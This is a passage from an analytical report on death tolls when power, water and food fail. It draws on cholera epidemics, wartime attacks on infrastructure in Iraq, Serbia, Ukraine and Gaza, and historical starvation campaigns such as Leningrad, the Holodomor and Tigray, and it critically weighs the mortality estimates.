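Of these cases, Zimbabwe's is the closest to a collapse of services without a war. Its economy had failed, and its waterworks often lacked electricity, spare parts and treatment chemicals. In Haiti, many people had never had safe water, and hardly anyone was immune to cholera because the country had no history of it.

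Early in Haiti's cholera epidemic, 6% of patients died. Routh, Loharikar and colleagues (2011) investigated 39 deaths outside health facilities in *Rapid Assessment of Cholera-related Deaths, Artibonite Department, Haiti, 2010*. They found that 59% of these people had not sought care and only 23% had taken rehydration salts at home. The death rate among patients fell as treatment reached more people. In South Sudan's recent epidemic, about half of the 1,624 deaths up to February 2026 still happened outside health facilities, according to ReliefWeb (2026).

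Yemen's fatality rate looks very low partly because "suspected" cases include many people with other kinds of diarrhoea. Treatment also reached many patients despite the war.

Sudan's first cholera epidemic in the table spread to all 18 states before the government declared it over on 3 March 2026, according to ReliefWeb's *Sudan declares an end to its cholera outbreak* (2026). In Khartoum, attacks on power plants cut electricity to water treatment stations, and daily cases rose from 90 to 815 in ten days in May 2025, according to Dabanga's *Sudan’s healthcare falters as cholera outbreak expands*. A new outbreak began in West Kordofan in May 2026. In July, UN News (2026) reported that it had killed 114 people, with a fatality rate of 13.7%, and that fighting was still blocking health care. By 29 September the outbreak had killed 250 people, but new cases were falling sharply, according to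 *Sudan*, a bulletin from OCHA, the UN's humanitarian office.

All of these counts are incomplete. *Risk factors for cholera mortality* cites an estimate of 95,000 cholera deaths a year worldwide, but Routh and colleagues note that countries reported only 4,946 in 2009. If Haiti's count had missed the same share of deaths, cholera would have killed nearly 2% of the population over more than eight years. The count probably missed a far smaller share, because so many foreign medical teams were in Haiti.

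### A city of a million people

How many people an epidemic kills depends on the attack rate (the share of the population who fall ill) and the case fatality rate. The table multiplies the two to estimate deaths in a city of a million.

| Attack rate | Deaths if 1% of patients die | Deaths if 13% die | Deaths if 50% die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 1,300 | 5,000 |
| 3% | 300 | 3,900 | 15,000 |
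| 8% | 800 | 10,400 | 40,000 |
| 15% | 1,500 | 19,500 | 75,000 |

An attack rate of 1% is close to Zimbabwe's, 3% is close to Hamburg's and 8% is close to Haiti's. The 15% rate comes from the Crimean War, in which 2,728 of 18,000 soldiers from Piedmont–Sardinia caught cholera and 1,230 died, according to *A Historical Review of Military Medical Strategies for Fighting Infectious Diseases*. A fatality rate of 13% fits patients who receive poor care, such as those in Nigeria in 1971, 12.8% of whom died, according to *Identifying and quantifying the factors associated with cholera-related death*.

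Treatment affects the death toll more than any other factor in the table. At Haiti's attack rate, 800 people would die with good care and 40,000 with none. In a worldwide collapse, cities' death tolls would probably be closer to those in the right-hand column, though sugar and salt would save some patients while supplies lasted.

Even the worst combination would kill 7.5% of the city. To kill half of it, cholera would have to make everyone severely ill, which happened in none of these epidemics. Most people who catch cholera have mild symptoms or none, according to *Oral cholera vaccine use in Zanzibar*. A healthy person has to swallow about 100 million bacteria to become severely ill, although a thousandth of that is enough for someone with little stomach acid. If the attack rate rose far above 15%, many of the extra cases would probably be mild, so the fatality rate would fall.

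### What slows an epidemic without outside help

Boiling makes water safe from all of these diseases, but an open fire can use about a kilogram of wood per litre. At two litres a person, a city of a million would burn 2,000 tonnes of wood a day just for drinking water, and few cities could keep that up for long.

Chlorine is much easier, since two drops of household bleach are enough for a litre of clear water. A one-litre bottle could treat a family's drinking water for a year, but bleach slowly weakens in storage, so people would need a new supply after about a year. UNICEF handed out water treatment chemicals in Khartoum, according to allAfrica's *Sudan War Exacerbates Risk of Cholera and Malaria*, but in a worldwide collapse nobody could send them.

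Wells saved people in Newcastle, but they are not always safe. Health officials tested Stockholm's 27 public wells in 1867 and judged only six even moderately fit to drink from. Deep wells usually have cleaner water than shallow ones, but many need electric pumps.

People who recover from cholera are immune for a few years, and mild infections also give some protection, so fewer people can be infected as an epidemic goes on. Vaccines can speed this up. Sudan's health ministry gave 20 million doses before the country's first epidemic ended (Bernama, 2026). The vaccination campaign depended on factories and aid from abroad.

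Leaving the city reduces crowding and the number of people sharing each water source, but some of those who leave are already infected. At an 1873 meeting of the *Chicago Society of Physicians and Surgeons*, a doctor reported that a third of residents had fled an infected district, some taking the feather beds on which patients had died. Dispersal could therefore start many new outbreaks, though most would probably be small. Koch thought that cholera seldom passes directly between people, and the residents of a village with several wells are unlikely to all be infected at once.

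These limits help explain why Hamburg, which had no effective treatment for cholera, lost only just over 1% of its people. But Hamburg's residents had food, and the epidemic ended within ten weeks. In a lasting collapse, dirty water could bring cholera back every few years, with typhoid and dysentery in between. Five epidemics as deadly as Hamburg's would kill about 6.5% of a city, though immunity would probably make the later ones smaller.

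Hunger could raise the toll well above that. Malnourished children often die of diarrhoea that well-fed children survive, and diarrhoea stops them from absorbing food. Where people lose clean water and food together, as in Iraq in 1991 and more recently in Gaza, it is very hard to tell which loss caused a death.

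## Wartime attacks on power and water

Armies have deliberately damaged power and water supplies in several wars, sometimes hitting the same systems again after crews repaired them. These attacks are the closest cases to a deliberate collapse. Their main weakness as evidence is that the same people usually also faced bombing, displacement or a trade embargo. Researchers rely mostly on household surveys to separate the causes.

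Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) forbids attacks on food, crops, drinking-water installations and other things civilians need to survive, if the purpose is to deny them those supplies. The treaty does not list ordinary power stations among these, so an army may attack one that is a military objective, unless it expects the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage.

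### Iraq in 1991

A US-led alliance fought Iraq for six weeks in early 1991, and its bombing badly damaged the country's electricity, water and sewage systems. The United Nations had already imposed sanctions in August 1990, when Iraq was importing about 70% of its food. Uprisings in the north and south followed the war, and large numbers of people fled.

Later that year, public health researchers surveyed households across the country. CESR, a human rights group, published the wider findings in *Health and Welfare in Iraq after the Gulf Crisis* (1991), which warned that Iraq needed spare parts for its power, water and sewage plants as well as food and medicine. Ascherio and colleagues reported the child deaths in *Effect of the Gulf War on infant and child mortality in Iraq* (1992). Interviewers independent of the Iraqi authorities visited 271 places and asked women aged 15 to 49 for the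 birth and death dates of all their children born since January 1985. They recorded 16,076 children, of whom 768 had died.

The same interviews therefore gave a death rate for the six years before the war and another for January to August 1991. After adjusting for the children's ages, Ascherio and colleagues found that mortality was 3.2 times as high after the war began (2.8 to 3.7). Adjusting also for region and for the mothers' age and education made little difference. They estimated 46,900 excess deaths among children under five in those eight months. The estimate assumes that, without the war and the sanctions, children would have died at the average 1985–1990 rate.

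Mortality rose about fourfold among children aged one month to five years, but less than twofold among newborns. This pattern fits deaths from infection and hunger, which threaten newborns less than difficult births do.

Lost power does not easily explain the regional pattern. Mortality rose 5.3-fold in the north and 3.4-fold in the south, but only 1.7-fold in Baghdad. A large city with piped water and sewers should have suffered at least as much as the provinces when the pumps stopped. The uprisings took place in the north and south, so fighting and flight probably caused many of the deaths there. If mortality had risen everywhere at Baghdad's rate, the excess would have been about 15,000 children. That figure still includes the effects of sanctions, but it may understate the effect of lost power elsewhere if repairs reached the capital first.

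### The dispute over deaths under sanctions

The sanctions and the surveys continued through the 1990s. *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq* (Dyson and Cetorelli, 2017) describes how the most famous survey results turned out to be false.

In 1995, a small survey in Baghdad for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization suggested that sanctions on Iraq had killed 567,000 children. The Iraqi government had supplied the field staff. In 1996 and 1997, other interviewers went back to the same women and could not confirm many of the deaths. Some turned out to have been miscarriages or stillbirths, but few people noticed the correction.

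The 1999 survey by UNICEF, the UN children's agency, looked much stronger. It covered 24,000 households in the centre and south of Iraq and 14,000 in the Kurdish north, and an independent panel found no problems with it. In the centre and south, it showed deaths of children under five rising from 59 per 1,000 births in 1990 to 116 in 1991 and 142 by 1998. UNICEF said 500,000 fewer children would have died between 1991 and 1998 if mortality had kept falling as it did in the 1980s. Again, the government had provided the field staff in the centre and south.

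Three large surveys after the 2003 invasion found no such jump, and all put child mortality in 1995–2000 at around 40 per 1,000. The organisers of the first, in 2004, were so surprised by the low numbers that they sent interviewers back to every household, and the rate was still low. Dyson and Cetorelli conclude that Saddam Hussein's government rigged the 1999 data to get the sanctions lifted. Women forget or leave out some deaths when asked years later, so the newer estimates could be too low, but the three surveys are unlikely to have all missed a doubling that lasted most of a decade.

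The newer surveys also cast doubt on the 1991 estimate, since they show only a slight rise in mortality that year. Fraud is a less likely explanation here because the interviewers were independent. Dyson and Cetorelli think the 1991 survey understated mortality before the war and overstated it afterwards. Many families gave no date of death, and they may have remembered recent deaths better than older ones.

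It is credible that child deaths rose in 1991, and rose most where there was rebellion and flight, but the estimate of 46,900 extra deaths is probably too high. Even that number would be less than 0.3% of Iraq's population of about 18 million. Claims that sanctions killed half a million children are not credible. Iraq began rationing food soon after the sanctions started, which probably saved many lives.

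### Serbia in 1999

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in the spring of 1999. In early May, its attacks on the power system left about 70% of Serbia without electricity. Engineers restored most of the supply within a day or so, but further attacks that month caused longer outages and water shortages in Belgrade. Human Rights Watch counted about 500 civilians killed by the bombing itself.

There is no good count of deaths from the outages, but there are strong reasons to think few people died. In May, people needed little heating and it was not yet very hot. Most outages lasted hours or days, so hospitals could run on generators, and the war ended in June, before stocks of food or fuel ran out. NATO also wanted the Yugoslav government to give in, and stopped bombing when it did.

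The power cuts in Serbia may still have killed some people. The New York, Iberian and Puerto Rican blackouts caused roughly 8 deaths per million people for each day without power. At that rate, five full days would have killed about 300 of Serbia's 7.5 million people, and 300 extra deaths from heart disease would be hard to notice during a war.

Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) report in *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict* that the Kosovo Memory Book, a list of the war's victims, classes only 281 of 13,517 deaths as indirect. This is weak evidence that power cuts caused few deaths, because most of the people listed died in the ground war, and such a list can easily miss someone who died at home of an untreated illness.

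### Ukraine since 2022

Ukraine is the longest case of an attacker repeatedly undoing repairs to a power system. Before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, the country had about 38 gigawatts (GW) of power generation that it could turn on when needed (International Energy Agency, *Ukraine's Energy Security*, 2025). It lost half of that to damage and occupation in the first year, and had only 12 GW left after the attacks of spring 2024. By October 2025, repairs and new equipment had raised the expected total to 17.6 GW. Russia then attacked again, and conventional power stations could supply only 10.5–12 GW in the winter of 2025–26, when demand peaked at about 18 GW (Stubbe, Usenko and Zachmann, *Lessons from last winter*, 2026).

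In August 2026, Ukraine's energy minister said that Russia had destroyed or damaged more than 80% of the country's generating capacity since 2022 (bne IntelliNews' *Russia will try and destroy the rest of Ukraine's power generation capacity*). Crews had repaired some of the damaged plants, so the share out of service at that time was lower.

#### Heating and water in the latest winters

Most flats in Ukrainian cities get their heat from hot water piped from a central plant, so an attack on that plant can leave a whole district cold even if it still has electricity. On 9 January 2026, with temperatures between −17°C and −20°C, nearly 6,000 apartment buildings in Kyiv lost heating and some also lost water, according to the Ukraine Health Cluster (2026), which coordinates health aid. A Red Cross volunteer in the nearby town of Boryspil told UN News that some flats were as cold as 5°C. On 8 February,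 the average outage across Ukraine's regions was almost 12 hours. By early March, it had fallen below two hours.

Some homes took much longer to recover. A woman interviewed by Doluda (2026), in *'Kyiv is not ready for this'*, said her mother's building had no heating for almost a month and a half and no hot water until the summer.

Kyiv had lost all the power generation inside the city by early November, before this winter's frosts, experts told NV in *Why autumn Russian strikes are already cutting power, subway runs, and water* (2026). In *A 20-kilogram scooter on the 12th floor* (2026), Harasym reports that two-thirds of 170 Kyiv readers surveyed had been without power for more than 12 hours at a stretch in the previous week, and a quarter for 20 hours or more. People with long outages have more reason to answer the survey, so these shares are probably too high for the city as a whole.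 Doluda adds that some foods have begun to disappear from Kyiv's shops.

#### What is known about deaths

Kyiv's authorities said in March 2026 that they had no record of anyone dying from the winter's power or heating outages, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Kyiv reports zero deaths from winter outages* (2026). They had recorded some hypothermia deaths, mainly among homeless people outdoors. People online blamed cold flats for the deaths of an 82-year-old man and an 88-year-old woman, but the authorities said forensic examiners had found that both died of chronic heart disease.

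The count of zero probably misses deaths from the outages, since official records also missed many deaths from cold in Texas in 2021. A doctor told the Kyiv Independent that the risk of death peaks five or six days after severe cold and can last for about three weeks. By then, a relative or coroner may not connect the death to the cold.

Higher estimates are not much more reliable. Al Jazeera's *In Ukraine, deaths from hypothermia rise as Russia attacks energy system* (2026) found reports of ten hypothermia deaths in two western regions with 5% of the pre-war population, and suggested there might have been nearly 200 nationwide. Scaling instead to the roughly 30 million people still living in government-held areas gives about 140. But those two regions had less damage than Kyiv or the east, and some people freeze to death in Ukraine every winter, so either figure could be too high or too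 low. The article also mentions at least 18 deaths from carbon monoxide.

*Winter's Toll* (Marvi, Sikder and colleagues, 2025) presents an online survey of 2,311 households about the first winter of attacks, 2022–23. Almost 4% reported a cold injury such as frostbite or hypothermia, rising to 10% among older adults, and three-quarters reported a respiratory infection or its symptoms. The survey did not estimate deaths. Coughs and colds are common in any winter, and without a normal winter for comparison the survey can't show how many of the infections were due to the attacks.

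A rough calculation shows how many deaths these sources could be missing. If three million people in Kyiv lost power for the equivalent of 30 full days, and died at the same rate as Texans did in 2021, the city would have had about 1,800 excess deaths. That may be too high, because two 12-hour outages with a warm meal in between are less dangerous than a full day in the cold. Researchers could settle the question with death registrations, but they would first need to know how many people were in the city. Kyiv's mayor said 600,000 had left by 22 January. Uncertainty about departures also caused a large disagreement over the death toll of Hurricane Maria in Puerto Rico, where a much smaller share of the population had left.

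#### How repairs and imports helped

Even several thousand deaths would be a tiny toll for Ukraine, a country of 30 million whose power supply Russia has attacked for four years. Stubbe and colleagues credit air defence and quick repairs. Crews often restored damaged parts of the high-voltage grid within hours or days, though more than 300 energy workers have been killed since 2022. After the attacks of late December 2025, crews restored power to nearly 750,000 households in Kyiv, UN News reported.

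Ukraine's neighbours also sent electricity. The country joined the European grid in March 2022, and after it raised its price caps in January 2026, its imports rose from an average of 775 megawatts to over 1,700, about a tenth of peak demand. Even with these imports and the surviving power stations, Ukraine was short of about a quarter of the electricity it needed at peak times. The grid operator could share out the shortage by cutting off each district in turn, which left people a few hours of power a day to pump water, cook and charge batteries. They would not have had those hours in a city that had lost all its power.

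Foreign equipment also helped. By late 2025, Ukraine had imported over €2.5 billion worth of batteries since the invasion, and generators and engines worth even more. At the water utility in Mykolaiv, solar panels and batteries kept one set of pumps running through a 12-hour blackout in January. Conditions are worse where fighting makes it hard for crews and aid to get through. REACH's *Ukraine Cold Spots Risk Assessment* lists limited repair capacity among the problems near the front line, and *Surviving the cold without electricity in Ukraine* (2026) reports that MSF staff were treating patients for hypothermia there.

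People also helped themselves. Many who left Kyiv went to relatives' houses in the countryside, which they could heat with wood or coal.

### Gaza since 2023

Gaza is the closest modern case to a whole population losing power, water and food at once. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, Israel announced a complete siege of the territory and cut off its electricity. Gaza's only power station ran out of fuel within days. Israel later let in some aid, in amounts that varied greatly, but blocked it completely from early March to mid-May 2025. During that blockade, it cut the power to a large desalination plant.

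#### The survey of January 2025

Spagat and colleagues carried out the best survey that separates violent from other deaths in Gaza. Around New Year 2025, their interviewers asked people in 2,000 households to list everyone who had been living with them on 6 October 2023, and then to say what had happened to each person since. Listing the household first made it harder to add the deaths of cousins or neighbours. The lists covered 9,729 people, of whom 393 had died violently and 64 had died from illness, accidents or other causes.

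Scaling the sample up to the whole territory gives 75,200 violent deaths (63,600 to 86,800) and 16,300 non-violent deaths by 5 January 2025. About 7,700 people would have died in that time without a war, so about 8,540 (4,540 to 12,500) of the non-violent deaths were excess deaths. The excess estimate is based on roughly 30 extra deaths in the sample.

In Gaza, violence killed about nine times as many people as the loss of services did. The loss of services caused about 8 extra deaths per million people a day, almost the same as in the New York, Iberian and Puerto Rican blackouts. But this roughly doubled Gaza's non-violent death rate, which is normally low because the population is very young, whereas in the other places it raised the death rate by about a third.

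#### Disagreements over the toll

The health ministry in Gaza had counted 49,090 violent deaths by the same date, about a third fewer than the survey. According to *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation*, recent studies have found no sign of systematic over-reporting, although some critics have accused the ministry of inflating its count. Other critics think the count misses people under the rubble. Jamaluddine and colleagues checked how far hospital records, an online survey and obituaries overlapped, and found that the ministry had missed about 40% of deaths from injuries up to June 2024.

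The dispute over indirect deaths is much wider. A 2024 letter in The Lancet suggested, based on earlier wars, that there might eventually be four indirect deaths for every violent one. With 75,200 violent deaths, that would mean about 300,000 indirect deaths, or more than 13% of the population. A group of doctors who had worked in Gaza estimated that 62,413 people had starved to death by October 2024. Spagat and colleagues say their results rule out both figures for the period they studied, although the letter's estimate included deaths still to come.

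The survey's estimate may be too low. Interviewers could not reach about a fifth of the population, who had stayed in the areas of heaviest fighting, where there was less aid, and they could not interview households with no survivors. But even if people in those areas had died of indirect causes at five times the rate found elsewhere, the total would still be only about 16,000.

Patients who depended on treatment did far worse than the general population. Spagat and colleagues cite a study in which about 40% of Gaza's dialysis patients had died or left. Gaza had only 1,000 to 2,000 dialysis patients, so this amounts to at most about 800 deaths.

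#### The famine finding of 2025

The survey ended before the worst hunger. In August 2025, the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), which UN agencies and aid groups use to grade food shortages, found famine in Gaza City and the area around it. The Israeli government rejected the finding.

The IPC classifies an area as being in famine when a fifth of households face an extreme lack of food, a large share of children are acutely malnourished, and hunger and disease kill at least two people per 10,000 a day. That death rate, equal to 200 per million, is about 24 times the rate of excess non-violent deaths that the survey had found, and would mean 100 deaths a day among the half a million people in the area.

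The IPC had good evidence about food and malnutrition, but it had to infer the death rate because so many deaths went unrecorded. The health ministry attributed fewer than 500 deaths to malnutrition up to the ceasefire of October 2025. The true number must be higher, since a malnourished child who dies of diarrhoea at home may never be counted, but nobody knows how much higher. After more food came in under the ceasefire, the IPC found that no part of Gaza was still in famine.

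### Desalination in the 2026 Gulf war

The Gulf states could run out of drinking water faster than almost anywhere else, because they have hardly any rivers and get most of it by removing salt from seawater. This takes a lot of energy, and many desalination plants are combined with power stations.

Both sides reported damage to desalination plants early in the 2026 war. Iran accused the United States of hitting a plant on Qeshm Island and said 30 villages had lost some of their water. Bahrain said an Iranian drone had damaged one of its plants but that supplies continued. These were statements by governments at war, and the incidents were too small to show what would happen if a whole Gulf country lost its desalination in summer. Residents would have to leave or get water from abroad within days or weeks, depending on how much water was stored.

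### How the four conditions differed

| Case | Area affected | Duration | Outside help | Repairs undone | Excess indirect deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Whole country | Months, with poor service for years | Limited by sanctions | Only during the six-week war | Under 46,900 children in eight months, including deaths from the uprisings |
| Serbia, 1999 | Most of the country | Hours to days at a time | Some | For a few weeks | No count, perhaps hundreds |
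| Ukraine, 2022–2026 | Most of the country | Daily outages for months at a time | Very large | Repeatedly | No count |
| Gaza, to January 2025 | Whole territory | 15 months | Restricted | Few repairs possible | 8,540 |

Years of repeated damage in Ukraine have not caused mass death, so an attacker who keeps undoing repairs is not enough by itself to cause it. But Ukraine has had open borders to the west, a working government and neighbours with electricity to spare. A worldwide collapse would take away the imported power, the spare parts and the places to flee to. Gaza had much less help than Ukraine, but excess indirect deaths in the first 15 months of the war were below 0.4% of the population. Its people were young, and lorries full of food were waiting a short drive away, ready to enter whenever Israel opened a crossing.

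The attackers' aims also limited the harm. NATO wanted a change of policy, and Israel eased its blockade under pressure from its allies. An attacker that wanted as many deaths as possible, or did not care how many people died, would have no reason to stop when a government surrendered or a famine began.

The most important difference between these cases may be food supply. Iraq rationed what it had, Serbia and Ukraine grow far more of most staples than they need, and some aid reached Gaza for most of the war. Gaza lost nearly all its outside food twice, for about two weeks in October 2023 and for more than two months in the spring of 2025. The IPC declared a famine there three months after the second blockade eased.

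## Historical records of deliberate starvation

Some governments and armies have kept food from whole populations for much longer than the blockades of Gaza lasted. This killed a much larger share of those populations than died in any of the blackouts. Historians estimate the death tolls from ration lists, burial records and police files, or by comparing censuses taken before and after.

### Famines since 1870

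In *The end of famine*, Alex de Waal (2018) of the World Peace Foundation at Tufts University counted 61 famines since 1870 that each killed at least 100,000 people. Together they killed just over 100 million. Almost half of the dead were in China and a quarter were in Europe and the Soviet Union. De Waal included cases that most lists leave out, such as the German army's starvation of more than 2 million Soviet prisoners of war, because he regards starvation as something people do to one another.

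A later count by de Waal, in *Natural Disasters and Man-made Famines*, sorts 68 famines by immediate cause. Armed conflict set off 36, government policy 11, genocide 5, and drought and other natural causes 16. Those last 16 all struck countries where economic output per person was below about $1,100 at 2011 prices, and nearly every country is now richer than that. De Waal adds that war and misgovernment have pushed a few countries back below that level. The threshold offers little reassurance for rich countries, because a lasting collapse could push them below it too.

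These categories involve judgement about whether a drought or the war around it was the main cause. The death counts are also rough. *Famine Datasets Methodological Annex* (De Waal, Hatton and Krifcher, 2025) raised the toll of China's famine of 1958–62 from 25 million to 36 million, and dropped Iraq in the 1990s after Dyson and Cetorelli showed that the estimates were inflated.

Famine deaths have fallen since 1945 mainly because famines have become less lethal, according to de Waal. Most victims used to die of infections such as measles, typhus and waterborne diseases, which vaccines and clean water now often prevent. A collapse would remove that protection. But children under five usually account for half to two-thirds of famine deaths, and rich countries have relatively few small children.

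The catalogue does not yet record how many people each famine affected, so a small but severe famine can look minor. For example, a 1953 famine on the Pacific island of Tikopia killed 280 of 1,753 people, or 16%. A few much larger populations have lost an even larger share of their people.

### Leningrad, 1941–44

German troops cut the last road into Leningrad on 8 September 1941, while Finnish troops closed in from the north. The German command had decided to starve the city instead of storming it. World History Encyclopedia's *Siege of Leningrad* puts the population at around 2.5 million and dates the end of the siege to 27 January 1944.

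According to EHNE, an online encyclopedia of European history, the city had only a few days' food when the siege of Leningrad began. Dmitri Pavlov, who managed the supplies, later published an inventory showing about 35 days' worth of grain and flour. Neither amount could last the winter, and Pavlov cut the ration several times. In November, people got between 125 and 375 grams of bread a day, with the least going to children, office workers and dependants. Bakers added cellulose and other fillers to the flour, so 125 grams gave perhaps 250 calories, about a tenth of what an adult needs. By January, most homes also had no electricity, running water or heating.

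The city registered about 11,000 deaths in November, more than 50,000 in December and around 100,000 each in January and February 1942. At the peak, roughly 1,400 people per million died every day, about seven times the IPC's famine threshold. Deaths peaked two to three months after rations were lowest, which fits the clinical evidence on how long people survive without food. By late summer, monthly deaths had fallen to about a tenth of the peak.

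Men tended to die before women, probably because they have less body fat and need more food. Old people, infants and refugees without ration cards were also among the early victims. Most victims died of starvation itself, often combined with cold. According to VoxEU, an economics site, this was typical of the Second World War famines in Europe and Japan, whereas elsewhere most victims died of infections.

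The siege ring around Leningrad had a gap at Lake Ladoga, to the east. Lorries brought food over the ice in winter, and boats took over when it melted. About 500,000 people left across the lake in early 1942, which cut the population to about a million, according to *1941-1942*, an article by History.com. More food was then coming in for the people who remained.

Leaving was also dangerous for people who were already starving. A breakdown in EncycloSearch's *Siege of Leningrad* gives 642,000 civilian deaths during the siege and another 400,000 during evacuations. The first figure is 26% of the encircled population, and the two together are 42%. Estimates vary because several organisations compiled them at different times from incomplete data. *The Confrontation Between Life and Death*, a study of the siege's history, warns that the number of ration cards in use is a poor guide to how many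 people were left, for example because some families hid a death to keep the card.

#### Crime and mutual aid

Police arrested more than 2,000 people for cannibalism, and theft and murder for ration cards became a constant threat. Those arrested were fewer than one in 1,000 residents, and most had eaten people who were already dead. Residents more often looked for food in less violent ways. *Making Peace with war*, a study of the city's wartime economy, describes people swapping tobacco for soldiers' food and gathering vegetables left in nearby fields. Others bought stolen food, or wrote to the city's leader, Andrei Zhdanov, to beg for help or report corruption.

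*The Leningrad Blockade, 1941-1944* (2012) draws heavily on party and police files, which also record people helping one another. Teams from the Communist youth league went from flat to flat, carried water and bread to residents too weak to queue, and took orphans to children's homes. Party officials had reason to exaggerate this work, while the police were looking for crime and disloyalty, so neither set of files gives a fair sample of how people behaved. But there was no uprising, and the rationing system never broke down.

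Leningrad lost between a quarter and two-fifths of its people even though it had a working government, strict rationing and some food arriving across Lake Ladoga. A city with none of these would probably lose a larger share.

### The Hunger Plan

The siege was part of a much larger German plan, which Kay (2013) traces to Herbert Backe, the second most senior official in Germany's food ministry. Between late 1940 and June 1941, planners worked out how to seize Soviet grain at the cost of tens of millions of lives. They meant to separate the fertile black-earth region in the south from the forested north, which included Moscow and Leningrad, and let the north starve. De Waal gives the target as 30 million deaths.

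About four million people actually died, according to an essay in The New York Review of Books. That is only about 13% of the target and around 6% of the roughly 65 million people under occupation, in German camps or inside Leningrad. The total seems to include more than 2 million prisoners of war and up to a million people in Leningrad. If so, no more than about a million died in all the occupied towns and villages together.

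In *The Nazi killing mentality*, an interview with Laurence Rees, the historian Adam Tooze attributes the shortfall to Germany having too few troops behind the front to starve 30 to 40 million people. He says starving whole cities proved "utterly unrealistic". Prisoners were easier to starve because they were already confined. Of about 3.3 million Soviet soldiers captured in 1941, some 2 million, or 60%, were dead by February 1942. Hunger was the main cause, though cold, disease and shootings also killed some of them.

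*Famine As an Instrument of Nazi Occupation Policy in Ukraine, 1941-44*, by Lysenko, Zabolotna and Maievs'kyi (2021), describes famine in cities that Germany occupied but could not seal off. In Kyiv, dependants were entitled to 200 grams of bread a week, less than a quarter of the smallest ration in Leningrad, and in December 1941 the shops gave out bread only twice. Residents walked to villages to exchange clothes and household goods for food. The occupiers limited how much food could enter the cities, fixed prices and at times banned street markets, but the trade went on. Money was of little use, since in the summer of 1942 a kilogram of bread cost 150 rubles at the market in Kharkiv, while workers in much of occupied Ukraine earned about 400 rubles a month.

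About 8,000 people in Kyiv died of hunger, cold and related illness between September 1941 and April 1942, or 2% of a population of around 400,000. In Kharkiv, the city administration counted 13,139 deaths from starvation in a year, about 3% of some 450,000 people. Both figures are probably too low. One Kharkiv official said some doctors recorded starvation deaths under other causes, such as "paralysis of the heart". But even if the true tolls were four times as high, they would be well below Leningrad's highest estimates. The most obvious difference is that people in Kyiv and Kharkiv could reach farms, though Ukraine's farmland is also much richer than the land around Leningrad.

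The plan fell short partly because of black markets and a shortage of troops. Lysenko and colleagues point out that Germany also needed healthy workers and a steady supply of food from the land it had conquered. An attacker with no use for the population would not have that reason to hold back.

### Confiscation from farmers in Ukraine

Access to farms helped people in occupied Kyiv, but a decade earlier Ukraine's farmers had been the main victims of a famine. The Soviet government forced them into collective farms, demanded more grain than they could spare, and sent brigades to search their homes for the rest. In January 1933, it barred peasants from leaving Ukraine to look for food, and by March police had sent back nearly 190,000 of those they caught. De Waal argues that collectivisation started the famine and that Stalin deliberately made it worse once he saw its effects. Historians still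 disagree about his intentions.

*Demography of a Man-Made Human Catastrophe* (Rudnytskyi, Levchuk and colleagues, 2015) estimated 3.9 million excess deaths in Ukraine between 1932 and 1934, about 13% of the population. It reconstructed the population year by year between the 1926 and 1939 censuses, and the result depends on how well it corrected for missing registrations and migration. An essay in The New York Review of Books puts the figure at 3.3 million, about 11% of the population.

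The Holodomor killed 16.5% of rural people and 4.0% of urban people, whereas a breakdown in transport would be expected to kill a larger share of people in the towns. The towns received meagre rations, while brigades took the villages' food. Most of the deaths came quickly. Ukrinform's *Holodomor killed 3 million Ukrainians in half a year* reports that about three million people died in the first half of 1933, after stocks had run out and before the next harvest was ready.

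### The blockade of Germany, 1914–19

A blockade that leaves farms intact kills much more slowly. During the First World War, the Allied navies stopped food and fertilizer from reaching Germany by sea. Cox cites estimates of 424,000 to 763,000 civilian deaths, or 0.5–1% of the population, in *The blockade in the first World War*. Germany still had most of its own farmland and ran a national rationing system.

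The blockade may not have caused all of these deaths. The army had taken farm workers and horses, and explosives factories used nitrogen that could have gone into fertilizer. 1914-1918-online's *Naval Blockade of Germany* gives a similar range of 478,500 to 800,000 deaths from hunger-related diseases, but describes the causal link with the blockade as unresolved. The evidence that children went short of food is stronger. Cox's *Hunger games* traces the damage through a large set of children's heights and weights, and finds that Allied food aid afterwards helped them recover.

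Germany's experience was closer to a long shortage than to a complete loss of food. It shows that an attacker can reduce a country's supplies without sending soldiers into it. After more than four years, the shortage had killed at most about one German in a hundred.

### Tigray, 2020–22

The war in Tigray, a region of about six million people in northern Ethiopia, lasted from November 2020 to November 2022. The Ethiopian government's blockade cut off electricity, telephones, banking and most aid, and left the region's dialysis centre short of supplies. Stimson Center's *Preventing Starvation Crimes* describes how Ethiopian, Eritrean and allied forces also destroyed things civilians needed to survive.

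The death toll is very uncertain. In April 2023, The Irish Times' *Nobody's talking about it* (2023) reported that a research group at Ghent University put civilian deaths as high as 813,418, most of them from starvation. One member said there was no chance that the number was below 200,000. A month later, Negash (2023) explained that the group had lowered its estimate to between 162,000 and 378,000 because the earlier one relied mainly on IPC grades of food shortage, which turned out to overestimate deaths from hunger. The new range is 3–6% of the population, down from a maximum of 14%.

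A survey of Tigrayans living abroad, *Conflict-attributable mortality in Tigray Region, Ethiopia*, suggests that violence killed more people than hunger. Respondents reported 310 deaths in Tigray during the war, 72% of them from deliberate injuries, and the researchers estimated more than 102,000 deaths among people aged 15 and over. Few respondents reported child deaths. Small children are usually the main victims of a famine, so either hunger killed fewer people than the Ghent group believed or emigrants seldom heard about young relatives' deaths. The revised range is the more useful estimate of total deaths, but nobody has a reliable count of deaths from hunger alone.

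### Whether starvation needs soldiers

The table gives each death toll as a share of the people exposed. Most of the population figures are rounded, and the Tigray toll includes deaths from violence.

| Case | Deaths | People exposed | Share who died | Who kept food away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet prisoners of war, to February 1942 | 2 million | 3.3 million | 60% | Camp guards |
| Leningrad, 1941–44 | 642,000 to 1.04 million | 2.5 million | 26–42% | Armies around the city |
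| Ukraine, 1932–34 | 3.3 to 3.9 million | 30 million | 11–13% | Brigades and police |
| Tigray, 2020–22 | 162,000 to 378,000 | 6 million | 3–6% | Armies and a blockade |
| Kharkiv, 1942 | 13,139 | 450,000 | 3% | Occupiers who restricted trade |
| Kyiv, winter 1941–42 | 8,000 | 400,000 | 2% | Occupiers who restricted trade |
| Germany, 1914–19 | 424,000 to 763,000 | 67 million | 0.5–1% | Navies |

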